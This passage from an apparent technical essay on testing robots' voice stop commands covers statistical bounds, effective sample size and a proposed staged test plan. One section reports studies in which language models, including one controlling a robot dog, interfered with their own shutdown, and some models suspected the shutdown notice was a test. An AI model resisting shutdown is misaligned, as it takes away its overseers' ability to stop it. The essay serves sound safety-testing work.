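Laboratory supervisors are also unusually alert, because they know the robot will make errors and often know which ones. The people in *Signal or 'Noise'*, who met errors in everyday use, were much slower to react. If every second run contains an error, the test measures a level of vigilance that nobody keeps up over months of daily use. Most runs should therefore contain no errors, which makes the test longer and more expensive.

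### How little twenty stops prove

Xiao and Cossovich stopped their arm 20 times out of 20. Suppose the true probability that a stop fails is $p$, and that the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

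For $n = 20$, that is 13.9%. Someone who says "stop" five times a day to an arm with that failure rate would go unheard about twice every three days.

| Stops without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

VITA-E's 30 stops and the filtered planner's 25 overrides are hardly stronger evidence than VoiceGuard's 20. To show that fewer than one stop in 1,000 fails, a test needs about 3,000 stops with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure.

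The same arithmetic applies to slow stops. If a stop that takes longer than half a second counts as a failure, then after 20 fast stops the true failure rate could still be as high as one in seven, however good the median looks. For false stops, the tester counts hours instead of trials. If none occurs in $T$ hours, the highest plausible rate is about $3/T$ per hour, so it takes six hours without a false stop to show that they happen less than once every two hours on average. Those hours count as evidence only if they include ordinary household noise.

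Three thousand trials aren't necessarily three thousand independent ones. If a detector struggles with one person's accent, it will miss that person again and again. A standard correction divides the number of trials $n$ by a factor that depends on how many each speaker contributes, $m$, and how strongly results from one speaker resemble each other, $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

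With 30 speakers who each say "stop" 100 times and a modest $\rho$ of 0.05, the 3,000 trials provide only as much information as about 504 independent trials, so the highest plausible failure rate is roughly 0.6% instead of 0.1%. Adding speakers lowers this limit much more than adding repetitions per speaker.

Machines can run most of the trials these numbers require. Fabian and colleagues could test their radio stop button 5,000 times because the handset switched itself and measured the robot's power output. A loudspeaker could play the command for a voice stop in a similar automated test. At one trial every 15 seconds, 3,000 stops would take 12.5 hours. Large trials with people are also feasible. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 120 volunteers made 3,585 corrections, though they made them by hand rather than by voice.

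### When a model prevents its own shutdown

A stop can also fail because the model controlling the robot acts against it. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. The signal was a button that the model saw a person press, so the result doesn't show how the robot would have responded to speech. With only ten physical trials, the result is consistent with any true rate from about 7% to 65%, so it doesn't conflict with the simulated one.

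The cause is in dispute. Palisade, an AI safety research group, had earlier found similar behaviour in a purely digital setting, where a model works through maths problems and learns partway that its machine is about to shut down. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by a team at Google DeepMind, suggests a simpler explanation than a drive to survive: the model's two instructions conflict, and it is unclear which has priority. The team built a similar setting, varied the wording, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version.

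| What the model knew | Went straight to shutdown |
|---|---|
| No advance notice | 7% |
| It should allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown had priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown would come only after it had finished | 100% |

The measure was strict: any action other than complying counted as a failure, even a harmless look around first, whereas Palisade counted only successful interference. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time once the priority was clear. A small replication published by BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, is consistent with this. o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's. The write-up gives a standard error of zero for the second result, but 100 runs without resistance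 are still compatible with a true rate of 3%.

Palisade's later evidence is less reassuring. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that the resistance came largely from one model, Grok 4. When the user's message asked for compliance, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of trials, o3 in 2% and Grok 4 in 72%. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown outranked every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, but on the models it did test, Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than its own.

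Unclear priorities therefore explain much of the behaviour in the maths setting, though perhaps not all of it. They may not explain the robot dog's behaviour, because explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced its resistance in simulation but didn't end it. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post also objected that the explanation leaves the main worry in place, because a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is following the reasoning that Soares and colleagues described, and a designer can't write an instruction against every form that reasoning might take. One reply was that a single general instruction to put the user's intent first might be enough. The maths experiments don't settle that, because the wording that worked mentioned shutdown specifically.

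For someone testing a robot, the size of the wording's effect matters more than its cause. A difference of a few sentences took the same model from 7% to 100%, so the tester has to use the exact standing instructions the robot will run with, and then vary them. The position of the instructions matters too. A designer would naturally put "always obey 'stop'" in the system prompt, the developer's standing text, but Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed the instruction they tested less often there than in the user's message.

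The models may also have treated the situation as a possible test. In the version where Gemini was told that a shutdown might come, it raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle in 89% of the failed runs. A robot's model could likewise treat a staged emergency as a test, so testers should also give stop commands during ordinary work. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

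### A proposed sequence of tests

The four stages below are a proposal, not an established procedure, and their thresholds are illustrative. The robot must pass each stage before the next one adds a source of realism.

| Stage | Set-up | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | All combinations of correction, moment, noise and cost, with recorded voices | No missed stops in 3,000, and no sign of avoidance after training |
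| 2. Robot without people | Loudspeaker, sensor dummy, lukewarm coloured water | No missed or late stops in 3,000, and forces and spills within set limits |
| 3. Trained supervisors | Live speech from outside the robot's reach, with a second person holding a wired stop button | False acceptance and false rejection within limits for each kind of correction |
| 4. Intended users | Slow movements, an empty cup and then a cool drink, with a caregiver at the button | Review of every missed stop and every injury or near miss |

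The third stage needs supervisors who believe their mistaken corrections, because people reading them from a script may sound less certain. The tester can give some supervisors a camera view that hides one of the cups, or move the tea after they have looked away, and explain the deception afterwards. With 60 supervisors giving 50 corrections each, this stage would also produce 3,000 corrections.

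The fourth stage tests the robot with the user's own voice, so the sessions should cover different times of day and some days when the user is unwell. An ethics committee would have to approve the study, and the user should be able to end any session without giving a reason.

If the robot fails at any stage, engineers return it to the stage where they can reproduce the failure. They also need to repeat the first two stages, which can run overnight, whenever the robot gets a new model. This applies even if the robot has a separate stop path, because with the new model it may move faster or hold the cup differently.
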